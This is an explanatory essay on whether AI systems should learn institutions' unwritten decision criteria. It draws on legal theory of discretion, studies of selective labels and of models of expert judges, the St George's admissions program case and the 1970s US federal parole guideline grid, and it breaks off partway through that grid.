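# Should AI Reproduce Institutional Discretion Whose Criteria Are Deliberately Unwritten?

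## How unwritten criteria work in admissions, hiring, grants and parole

Universities, employers, research funders and parole boards all judge people partly by criteria that appear in no official statement. For example, suppose a man in California has served fourteen years for second-degree murder and become eligible for release. A commissioner of the state's Board of Parole Hearings and a deputy question him about his upbringing, the crime, his conduct in prison and his plans, and then the commissioner announces whether he is suitable for parole. Under state law, the Board must "normally" grant release and may refuse only if he poses "an unreasonable risk to public safety". Regulations list fifteen factors that bear on the question. These include whether his offence showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering", which counts against him, and whether his activities in prison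 suggest that he can now live within the law, which counts in his favour. The list gives no weights, so the commissioner has to decide how far good conduct in prison makes up for a callous crime.

In *The Recon Approach*, Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021) invented a prisoner to plot his case among the most similar real ones and mark which of those ended in release.

An institution that uses an AI system in a decision like this has to base the system's standard on its past decisions, a later outcome such as rearrest, or written instructions. This is awkward for an institution that has chosen to leave its criteria unwritten, and people disagree about what it should do.

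### What the four institutions publish

Parole is the most open of the four. The Board must produce a public transcript of every hearing, and the commissioner explains the decision aloud. But according to Bell and colleagues, there are about 6,000 hearings a year and most transcripts run to 100 to 150 pages, so hardly anyone can compare the reasons across cases or tell whether a man whom the Board refused differs from hundreds whom it released. In 2019 the Board scheduled 6,061 hearings and granted parole 1,184 times, about one in five, under a statute that requires it to "normally" grant parole. A court will overturn a refusal only if the record holds "no modicum" of evidence that the prisoner is dangerous now. A prisoner who is refused may wait three to fifteen years for the next hearing.

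A university admissions reader works from a file that contains a transcript, essays, letters from teachers, a list of activities, some data about the applicant's school and perhaps test scores. The reader scores the file or writes a note on it, and often a second reader or a committee decides the outcome. Universities call this holistic review, which here means judging a whole file or person without a published formula or fixed weights. It is the usual method in the United States. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 College Board survey sent to about 2,800 institutions, of which more than 300 replied. Among those that replied, 88% used holistic review for at least some applicants, and 38% used a formula for at least some. Among colleges that admit fewer than 40% of applicants, only 14% used a formula for anyone.

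Respondents readily named the factors that mattered to them. High-school grades were very important to 87%, and 81% rated essays very or somewhat important. Half rated nine or more factors at least somewhat important. But without knowing how those factors are weighted, an applicant can learn little about what happens when their grades are strong and their essay is weak, or the reverse.

Hiring is more private. The employer advertises the job's duties, required qualifications and sometimes pay. Someone narrows down the résumés, a few people interview, and a manager chooses. The employer doesn't publish why it chose one finalist over another, and in the United States a private employer generally doesn't have to explain the decision to rejected candidates. The manager may say that the winner was "a better fit", a phrase that could cover almost any reason.

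In grant-making, several people share the judgment. The funder publishes its criteria. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, has long asked reviewers to assess a proposal's intellectual merit and broader impacts. Outside experts score the proposals and debate them in a panel, and the funder's programme officer then makes a recommendation based on the panel's advice. Applicants usually get the written reviews, but they seldom learn how the panel weighed a safe project against a bold one, or that the officer passed over a high-scoring proposal because the programme already had three projects like it.

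### What discretion is

Discretion here means authority to choose among outcomes where no rule fixes the answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished weak and strong senses of the word, using the example of a sergeant. If a lieutenant orders the sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because he has a standard but must use judgment to apply it. (Dworkin also counted as weak the discretion of an official whose decision nobody above can overturn.) If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because his superior has given him no standard for choosing. Others can still blame him for a stupid or spiteful choice, but any five men will satisfy the order.

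The California commissioner has weak discretion, because the law sets a standard, public safety, and she must use judgment to apply it. The Board's own review unit can reverse her decisions, and so can the Governor in murder cases, though the Governor's office looks at only a small fraction of refusals. A hiring manager whose boss says "any of these five would do, you pick" has strong discretion. The difference matters for AI because a model that copies the commissioner can be judged by a standard that exists outside her decisions, while a model that copies the manager can be judged by little except the manager's own choices.

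H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's predecessor in the Oxford chair of jurisprudence, defined discretion more narrowly in his essay *Discretion*, which he wrote at Harvard in 1956 and the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2013. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. Someone who chooses a martini over a sherry because she likes martinis exercises no discretion, and neither does someone who follows the rule to stand for the national anthem.

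Dajović's *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* goes through Hart's main example in detail. A young hostess laying the table for her first dinner party must decide whether to put out beautiful old silver knives that are heavy and not very sharp. She wants both a handsome table and comfortable guests, but no rule ranks one above the other, and she can't be sure how the evening will go. People would be more likely to call her choice wise or foolish than right or wrong. Hart also thought that weighing the competing interests makes the initial aim more definite. Admissions committees are often in her position. They don't fully know what sort of class they want until they have argued over the files, so part of the standard may not exist yet when somebody asks for it in writing.

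Hart distinguished avowed discretion, which lawmakers grant openly, such as the power to issue fishing licences, from tacit discretion, which officials have when a rule turns out not to settle a case. Nearly all the discretion in admissions, hiring, grants and parole is avowed. Tacit discretion in Hart's sense also differs from tacit criteria, which the next paragraphs discuss.

### Why the criteria stay unwritten

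The hostess has discretion whether or not she explains how she weighed beauty against comfort. Similarly, an institution could write down much of how it judges and still keep its freedom to judge. There are at least four reasons it might not write this down.

An institution's criteria may be tacit, meaning that deciders use them but can't put them into words. A parole commissioner may feel sure that one man's remorse is real and another's is rehearsed, but be able to explain the difference only by saying that she has heard a lot of both. Her certainty may come from skill or from a private sensitivity, and the two could feel much the same to her. Bell and colleagues describe one such sensitivity, where a commissioner reacts more strongly than others to crimes against children and grants parole less often in those cases.

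Other criteria stay unwritten for political reasons, because people who agree on a case would not agree on a principle. A grant panel may agree to fund a study of soil bacteria while one member admires the method, another wants to give a young scientist a start, and a third thinks the whole field is underfunded. If the funder made them settle on a principle first, they might still be arguing when the money had to go out.

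A college may have a strategic reason to leave a criterion unwritten. Suppose its readers prefer applicants who stuck with one activity for years over applicants who collected ten. If the college announces this, next year's applicants, including those who dabbled, will describe one activity at great length. This is called gaming, which means changing how one looks to a decision-maker without changing the quality the decision-maker is trying to judge.

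Institutions also leave criteria unwritten for legal reasons. If an employer's managers dislike gaps in a work history, that preference hurts mothers more than most other applicants. A lawyer has a much easier case if the preference is written in a memo than if it must be inferred from a list of who got hired. Universities have had a similar worry about written criteria since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against considering race in admissions.

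Only the last three reasons involve deliberate silence, since a person who cannot state a criterion has not chosen to withhold it. In practice the reasons mix, and an institution can sincerely give one when another matters more. Institutions may be more comfortable telling the public that a criterion can't be put into words than that their lawyers prefer not to have it written down.

Leaving criteria unwritten can also hide one that nobody would defend. Earlier research that Bell and colleagues cite found that California prisoners without a privately paid lawyer were less likely to win parole, although being able to pay for a lawyer is not one of the fifteen factors. Paid lawyers may simply present cases better, but prisoners who can't afford one are still at a disadvantage. The evidence on race conflicts. One study of 426 youth-offender hearings found that Black candidates were more likely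 to be denied parole, while another, of 754 hearings, found no statistically significant effect. Both samples are small compared with the 6,000 hearings held each year, partly because researchers had to read the transcripts by hand.

### Three ways to give a machine the task

A single college application can serve as an example. The applicant has good grades in hard courses and middling test scores. She has no clubs or prizes because she works twenty hours a week in her family's shop. She qualifies for an application fee waiver, and neither of her parents went to college. The percentages for her in the next two paragraphs are invented.

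An *imitation model* learns from an institution's past decisions. In admissions, it learns from old files labelled "admit" or "reject" to predict which label the office would give a new one. Suppose that for ten years the office's readers seldom took anyone with an empty activities list. The model gives a new applicant with an empty list a 15% chance of admission. This may be an excellent forecast of what the office would do, but it doesn't show whether the readers had a reason or only a habit. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem in bail decisions. When they trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behaviour, they concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the judges seemed to respond to noise as if it were signal. A model that copied those judges faithfully would also copy whatever part of that error was regular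 enough to learn.

An *outcome model* learns from a later result that the university chooses, such as graduation within six years. It learns which features of a file are associated with that result. The university has admitted a handful of students with jobs like hers, and nearly all of them graduated, so the model gives her a 90% chance and she gets in. But by choosing graduation, the university has written down a criterion, and a much narrower one than its readers were using. It may also want people who will speak up in class or keep the orchestra going. *Judging facts, judging norms* makes a related point about courts, which use a factual prediction, that a defendant will reoffend, to decide what bail or sentence the defendant ought to get. The paper finds that models trained on factual labels judge differently from models trained on people's judgments of the same material.

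A *prompted model* is a general language model that follows a written instruction and has not been trained on the institution's decisions. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes one used by an undergraduate research programme. Its instruction was to score applications for passion, clarity of purpose and resilience, and to cite evidence for the scores. The instruction also included a few examples for calibration, which introduced a small amount of imitation. The model replaced a team of human graders, but the programme's coordinator still drew up the shortlist. On that rubric, the shop worker would probably score well for resilience. Her score for passion would depend on her essay and on whether the model interprets her twenty hours a week in the shop as a sign of passion or of necessity.

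A language model's admissions decisions can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2025) tested four small open models on 30,000 synthetic applicant profiles. For colleges that accept between 30% and 50% of applicants, Gemma 2 admitted 74.2% when the prompt gave only that range, and 33.3% when it gave the college's exact acceptance rate. Mistral admitted more than 40% even at colleges that accept fewer than 15%. Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everybody until the researchers asked for a short justification, after which its rates looked normal. In the other three models, with academic performance held constant, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87 when the prompt left out the exact rate, although the instruction didn't mention fee waivers. Larger and newer models may be steadier, but they would still have to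 fill in whatever the instruction leaves out.

So the imitation model rejects her, the outcome model admits her, and the prompted model could do either, though none of them is faulty. The first predicts what the office would have decided, the second predicts what she will do, and the third measures how well her file matches the words in its prompt.

An institution's reason for leaving its criteria unwritten also limits how it can give them to an AI. If the criteria are tacit, nobody can write them into a prompt, and past decisions may be the only record of them. If the reason is strategic, the institution can already state the criteria and could put them in a confidential prompt. A panel that left them unwritten for political reasons has no agreed wording for a prompt, but it does have a record of cases its members agreed on. An employer that fears lawsuits may dislike all of these options,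 because prompts and training data are both documents.

### Selective labels

The outcome model was trained on only a handful of students like the shop worker because its data covered only people the university had admitted. Nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have graduated there. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for people whom an earlier decider accepted or released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will miss his court date only if the judge releases him. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is pervasive, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

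Let X be what the file contains, let Y = 1 mean that the person does well, and let D = 1 mean that the human decider said yes. The university wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that someone with this file would do well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the university's records instead give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among people with this file whom the readers picked.

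*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand, adapted here to admissions. Of 100 applicants, 90 have jobs (x = −1), 10 belong to clubs (x = 1), and all 100 would graduate. The model estimates the chance of graduating as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is its only adjustable number and lies between 0 and a ceiling B. Training chooses the θ that minimizes the average error on the outcomes in the data.

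If the university could see all hundred outcomes, that error would be 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)). Raising θ improves the forecast for the ten but worsens it for the ninety, so the error rises as θ increases from zero. Training therefore stops at θ = 0, and the model treats both groups alike. If the university instead starts with some θ above zero and admits only people whose score θx is at least zero, it admits the ten with clubs, and all ten graduate. The error on the visible data is then log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps shrinking as θ grows, so training pushes θ up to its ceiling, B. With B = 3, the model gives applicants with clubs a 95% chance of graduating and applicants with jobs a 5% chance, although the true figure is 100% for both. Next year the university admits the applicants with clubs again, and the new data look like the old.

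Valdrighi and colleagues designed this case to be the worst possible. A model with a second adjustable number could learn to predict that everyone graduates. Its predictions for the ninety would be correct, but only by coincidence, because it would have no evidence about them.

Past decisions are harder to learn from when the decider saw something that the file does not record, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses. Suppose admissions readers accepted applicants with poor grades only after an excellent interview, and nobody kept notes. Those students do well. A model trained on their files will link poor grades with success and rate the next applicant with poor grades far too highly, because it cannot take the interview into account. This is likely to be common where criteria are unwritten, because the facts that deciders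 relied on often go unrecorded too.

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) argues from a formal model and a study of résumé screening that an algorithm can overcome the bias in its historical training data only if the human decisions behind the data were noisy enough. Inconsistent decision-makers sometimes select people they would usually reject, and those people's results show what the usual habits missed. If the bias is consistent, the algorithm codifies it or makes it worse.

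An imitation model doesn't need the missing outcomes for rejected applicants, because it is trained on the office's decisions, which were recorded for every file. But those records don't show whether the decisions were good. A prompted model can start work without any outcome data, but checking its choices against graduation rates requires the same missing data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as the fact that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system people hope to improve.

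### Four positions

Some people would train a model on the institution's past decisions, because they think those decisions capture its standard better than any written statement could. Others would not use models until the institution has written down its criteria and taken responsibility for them. Defenders of human judgment would leave these decisions to people and accept the resulting delay and inconsistency. Bell and colleagues would also let people decide, but would then use AI to study how they decide, looking for patterns across thousands of decisions and for individual cases worth reviewing.

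## The case for training AI on past decisions

The argument for training a model to imitate past decisions starts from the authority of the people who made them. A university, for example, appoints people to choose its students. Their thousands of past decisions reflect whatever they thought mattered, including criteria that were never published in the prospectus. A model trained on those decisions applies the admissions office's own standard, as far as it can be learned from the files.

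One selective American university trained models on its past decisions for roughly this reason. It had stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic, and applications had risen. It began showing its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the office was to admit each applicant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) explains that college grades, an alternative target for the models to predict, were not available when people applied. Grades would also have missed much of what the office wanted, because it had several aims in putting together a class.

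An institution can also train an imitation model without its members agreeing on principles. The members of the grant panel that funded a study of soil bacteria for three different reasons could train a model on their decisions without discovering that their reasons differed.

Another argument for training AI on past decisions is consistency. A reader who has just finished three brilliant applications may be hard on the fourth, which a colleague might have loved. A model gives the same file the same score every time. Supporters can also point to research from around 1970 in which simple models of experts' judgments predicted outcomes better than the experts did.

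### Goldberg's clinicians

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's eleven scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and rated the patient on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

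For each psychologist, he found the eleven weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then used each weighted sum to make predictions and compared them with the psychologist's own.

The model was more accurate than its psychologist in 86% of comparisons. The average correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The gain was small, but building the models required no information about outcomes. In a harder test, Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and compared it with the psychologist on the other nine tenths. The models were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

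Psychologists of the period thought that reading these profiles meant seeing patterns that adding up the scores could not capture. Admissions readers say much the same about holistic review.

### Why a copy can beat the original

Goldberg explained the result with the lens model equation, which breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judge's ratings and what actually happened.
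- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the information in the file tracks the outcome.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the same information reproduces the judge's ratings.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights things much as the outcome does.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over. It is positive when the judge's departures from the simple rule tend to be right.

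The model of the judge is itself a weighted sum, so a weighted sum predicts its outputs perfectly. Its Rs is therefore 1, the second term of the equation is zero, and its accuracy is G·Re.

Suppose an admissions reader has G = 0.8, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.7. If C is 0, her departures from her usual rule are no better than noise, and her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The model of her judgments has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. But if C is 0.3, because she interviews applicants and learns things that aren't in the file, the second half of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.17. Her accuracy is then about 0.51, higher than the model's. With these values of G, Re and Rs, she needs a C of about 0.25 to match the model.

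In Goldberg's data, the typical psychologist had a C of 0.08 and, by the same arithmetic, needed about 0.13. So the psychologists saw something in the profiles that a weighted sum missed, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that insight.

They also had no information that the model lacked, which favoured the model. An admissions reader, by contrast, has essays and letters, and a parole commissioner spends hours watching a man answer questions. A modern language model can read the essays and the hearing transcript, so models can use more of this information than they could in 1970, but they still can't use what people notice in the room and never write down.

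When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, because averaging had already cancelled most of the individual slips. An institution that can afford to have many people read every file therefore has little accuracy to gain from a model of them. Few can afford this, but the model of the whole group still beat the typical psychologist, who scored 0.28.

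### Dawes and the random weights

Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, tested the idea on real admissions. In the spring of 1969, faculty in his university's psychology department rated 111 graduate students admitted between 1964 and 1967, all of whom were still enrolled, had finished or had failed. The five-point scale ran from "outstanding" down to "dropped out of the program in academic difficulty". Dawes compared these ratings with the admissions committee's original scores and with those from a model of the committee that used only applicants' Graduate Record Examination scores, their college grades and the selectivity of their college.

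*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the committee's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, while the model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25, even though the committee had seen much more than the three facts the model used. College grades alone did slightly better than the committee, at 0.21, according to Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), a summary of Dawes's original 1971 article. Dawes concluded that the committee was trying to judge other qualities that it could not name "except perhaps on a vague verbal level", and that trying to do so made its judgments worse.

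This evidence is too weak to condemn tacit criteria. The committee had changed its scoring scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's figure of 0.19. With so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The faculty could also rate only admitted students. This probably lowered the committee's figure more than the others, because the committee had used its own scores to choose those students.

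The evidence is more convincing across several studies, in which models of people's judgments usually predicted better than the people themselves. At the University of Illinois, 80 graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades, and the model of each graduate student's judgments did better than that graduate student. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers identified future bankruptcies slightly better than models of them did, 74% against 72%. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and reanalysed the data, most of the models did better than the loan officers they were based on.

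In 1971 Dawes gave much the same explanation as Goldberg. He argued that experts have sound principles but apply them badly because they get tired, bored or headachy, and that a model extracts the principles without those lapses. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he quoted that explanation and said he had been wrong.

He had asked an assistant to build models whose weights were random in size but sensible in direction, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. They made 10,000 models for each data set. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome.

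| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On average, random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights beat both in every case. The models of the experts seem to have done well mostly because they applied some reasonable rule the same way every time, and very little of the gain came from anything particular to the experts' rule.

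This weakens consistency as an argument for imitation. A department can get consistency by adding up grades and test scores with equal weights, without using any past decisions. People still have to say which facts matter and whether each counts for or against an applicant. That is easy for grades but much harder for essays, because nobody can say which measurable feature an essay should have more of. If imitation has an advantage over a simple written formula, it should be with material like essays.

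### Copying expert judgment in 2026

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained language models on the publication records of eight fields. In management, they took 4,479 research ideas from published articles and labelled each with the standing of the journal that accepted it, using four tiers. They then tested how well the models could identify the tier of 120 new ideas, 30 from each tier, so random guessing would get 25% right. Each idea consisted of a research question and its theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal.

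The best model scored 59.2%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members took the same test, rating eight ideas each, and averaged 36.2%. The majority view of the editors who rated each idea, excluding ties, scored 41.6%. Eleven leading general models, given only a prompt with written criteria based on expert advice, averaged 31.1%.

The editors barely agreed on which tier an idea belonged in, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They shared a rough sense of better and worse but set the boundaries between tiers differently. Yet the journals' combined decisions, made by similar people over many years, were regular enough for a small model to learn. This is the best recent support for the claim that an institution can have a standard that none of its members could write down. A model trained to reason in words before answering reached only 40.3%,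 which also fits the idea that the standard is hard to put into words.

Still, the study shows only that the models were better than the editors at predicting where work had appeared, which doesn't establish that they were better at recognizing good ideas. The correct answer was always the tier of the journal that had published the article, so an editor who thought a top journal had published a dull idea was marked wrong. The models had also studied thousands of examples with the answers attached, while the editors had no practice at this particular test. And the journals had based their decisions partly on methods and results, which the test left out. Gong and colleagues warn that publication is only a proxy for merit, and that their models may inherit a preference for safe work over novel work. They propose using the models to sort submissions, with people judging the uncertain ones. Across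 the eight fields, the tenth of predictions in which the models were most confident were right 94.6% of the time.

This result is still encouraging for an institution with tacit criteria, because it suggests that past decisions can convey a standard that a written prompt doesn't. But the method learns any regular pattern in those decisions, which can include discrimination, as a medical school in London had already found.

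### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's, wrote a program to do the first sorting of applications. He wanted to save his colleagues work, and the school hoped the program would also make selection more consistent. He studied how the staff chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

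The program gave women and applicants with non-European names a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law.

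The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission criticized staff who did not know what the program contained, as well as those who knew and failed to report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program does, and that no one person be solely responsible for any stage. It chose not to serve the school with a formal notice. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

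Defenders of the program could reply that it introduced no new bias. The editorial describes it as "merely reflecting" a bias that was already in the system. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Selection panels at the other schools may also have been biased, with no program to expose it.

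The program did make the bias unusually easy to see. Collier recalls on his blog that he asked William Evans, an administrator who was entering applications, to enter the same applicant twice, once as a white man and once as a non-white woman. The man scored 19 and would get an interview, while the woman scored 37 and would not. Nobody could run that test on a selection panel, because its members would notice the same file under a different name.

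But anyone at the school could have tested the program years earlier. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Perhaps it looked right to them because it chose as they would have. Evans raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. When Collier confronted him, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." Ease of testing is a good reason to build a program, but not to let it decide who gets an interview.

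This weakens the argument from consistency. Goldberg had quoted a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception, a model of them will reproduce it. Modelling removes only the errors that vary from day to day or from one reader to the next. A prejudice that most of the panel holds is part of the rule the program learns, so the program will apply it to every applicant. Under the old system, an applicant with a foreign name might have been assigned a reader who didn't share the prejudice. Deleting surnames might not have fixed the program, because other facts in a file can act as proxies for them.

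There was also less inconsistency to remove than the school may have supposed, so St George's mainly saved staff time. If the program's scores had a correlation of 90–95% with the panel's, the panel was following something close to the program's rule most of the time. In the lens model, when C is zero, a judge with an Rs of 0.9 is 90% as accurate as the model.

### What high agreement proves

A close match with past decisions shows that a program can predict them, though sometimes it is weak evidence even of that. The university that Lee and colleagues studied admitted 5.44% of the applicants in their sample, so a program that rejected everyone would have matched its decisions 94.6% of the time.

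The researchers used a better measure, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one. They built two models the same way, but trained one on a single year of decisions and the other on that year and the year before. The models scored 86.9% and 87.8% on decisions they had not learned from, so the university would have had little reason to prefer either. Yet when both models ranked the same 19,545 applicants, they put 73.2% of them in different tenths of the ranking. Many of these applicants moved by only one tenth, but about a fifth of all applicants moved by three or more. The models disagreed most about applicants in the middle.

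Each of these models is consistent with itself, but an applicant in the middle could move up or down three steps depending on how many years of old files the model was trained on. She has no more reason to accept that than a decision swayed by a reader's headache. It did little harm in this case because officers made the decisions and used the score as one of many inputs. Lee and colleagues randomly varied which model's score the officers saw. Showing the higher of two differing scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. If the university had admitted applicants by score alone, the choice of training years would have determined some of the outcomes.

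When places were limited, past decisions also depended on who else applied, and the applicants change every year. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) make this point in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* with the example of a music director who wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists. After admitting every cellist and the same number of violinists, the director fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the director admits the cellist and a violinist who would otherwise have been rejected, and two bassists lose their places. The violinist's application is the same in both cases, so a model that scores each application separately cannot get both decisions right.

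Dong and colleagues prove that a model that scores applicants one at a time and takes the top of the list can exactly reproduce a school's decisions only if the school, in effect, ranks everybody on a single scale. Selective colleges say they try to build a balanced class instead. In data from New York City's high school admissions, the researchers found that predictions got worse as the applicant pool became less like the one in the training data, and worsened most for schools whose rules made each decision depend more on the other applicants.

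Both standards and applicants change over time. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on work published after June 2025. It got 46.7% right, while the same kind of model trained on recent data got 58.3%. The model trained on older articles assigned the top grade about 50% too often, because the journals had become harder to get into.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model regularly on new human decisions. If an admissions office lets the model choose, next year's training data will consist of the model's own choices, which contain no new information about what the office wants. The office would have to keep paying people to read some of the files without seeing the model's score, so the model would save less work than intended.

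## The case for writing the criteria down first

Regular retraining keeps a model close to an admissions office's current practice, but it never requires anyone to defend that practice. Some people think an institution should have to write down what it is looking for and how much each thing counts, and defend those choices, before it lets another person or a machine apply the standard on its behalf.

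The idea goes back to Kenneth Culp Davis, an American professor of administrative law who published *Discretionary Justice* in 1969. Lawyers in his field mostly studied the agencies that regulated business, where formal hearings and judicial review kept the quality of decisions fairly high. Davis thought justice was much worse in policing, prosecution, welfare and parole, where hearings and judges seldom helped. He proposed three remedies. Legislators and agencies should confine discretion by limiting what an official may decide. Agencies should structure it by publishing policies, following precedents and giving reasons. A second person should check the result.

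Davis didn't want rules everywhere. Remington, in a review of Davis's *Discretionary Justice*, took the book to imply that each kind of decision has a best point between fixed rules and total discretion, and that researchers should try to find it.

Davis was writing about officials, but his argument may be stronger for AI. A colleague can ask a commissioner why she denied a man parole, and she may change her mind while answering. If the institution gives her work to an AI system without stating her criteria, it can check the system only against her past decisions, including the bad ones. So an institution that can't state its criteria shouldn't delegate the decisions to AI.

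In the 1970s, the US Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners could go free, tried something close to writing the criteria down first. It was about to hand routine cases to a larger staff of hearing examiners, and it wanted a written policy for them to follow.

### What the board found out about itself

Dawson (1966), in *The Decision to Grant or Deny Parole*, wrote that parole decisions lay almost entirely within the board's discretion. According to Gottlieb (1982), in *Federal Parole and Federal Sentencing*, a federal prisoner had a brief interview without a lawyer, the examiner sent a recommendation to Washington, and the board announced its decision without explanation. A booklet for prisoners warned that a factor important in one man's case might not even come up in another's. Davis described the board's performance as "about as low in quality as anything I have seen" in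 the federal government.

In 1969 the board asked for a government grant to study its own decisions, and two criminologists, Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins, led the work. The board's chairman, Maurice Sigler, explained why the study was necessary at a national conference in January 1973. He said the board didn't know whether it was using the right factors, and that "most often we do not even know what factors they are". The board told the public that it considered the offence, education, military service, drinking and many other things, but he couldn't say whether a good military record outweighed a bad history with alcohol.

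Gottfredson, Cosgrove and colleagues report in *Classification for Parole Decision Policy* (1978) that parole board members often denied having any general policy and said they decided each case on its merits. The researchers suspected that a large number of these decisions would reveal a policy anyway.

For six months, board members filled in rating scales as they decided real cases involving young offenders. The three ratings that mattered most were the severity of the offence, the prisoner's prognosis (his chance of staying out of trouble after release) and his conduct in prison. At a prisoner's first hearing, the severity and prognosis ratings predicted fairly accurately how long the board would make him wait for a review. At the review, the decision to release him depended strongly on his conduct.

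Gottlieb notes that the board had claimed to be interested in a prisoner's future rather than his past, yet the severity of the offense had the most influence at first hearings. That is partly because these prisoners had usually arrived less than three months earlier and had done little in prison that could be judged. Still, prisoners who believed the board would have misunderstood what determined their release dates.

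### How past decisions became a grid

The researchers suggested that the board itself rank offences by severity and decide how long each sort of prisoner should serve. The members doubted that they knew enough about this kind of tool to do so, and asked instead for a table of what they had done over the previous two years.

To build it, the researchers found the median time served for each type of offence, which half of the prisoners exceeded. They then grouped offences with similar medians into six levels of severity. For prognosis, they gave each prisoner a "salient factor score", with one point for each of eleven statements that was true of him. These included that he had never been in prison before, had finished high school, had worked or studied for at least six of the past 24 months, planned to live with his wife or children and, oddly, had acted with an accomplice.

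They then calculated the median time served for each combination of severity and score, smoothed out irregularities by eye and put a range around each median. They settled the width of the ranges in informal talks with board members and examiners, and admitted that it was arbitrary. The adult version, in months, looked like this:

| Severity of offence (example) | Score 9–11 | Score 6–8 | Score 4–5 | Score 0–3 |
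|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (minor theft) | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low to moderate (unplanned theft) | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
| Moderate (vehicle theft) | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High (selling heavy narcotics) | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high (armed robbery) | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |
| Highest (murder, kidnapping) | too few cases | too few cases | too few cases | too few cases |

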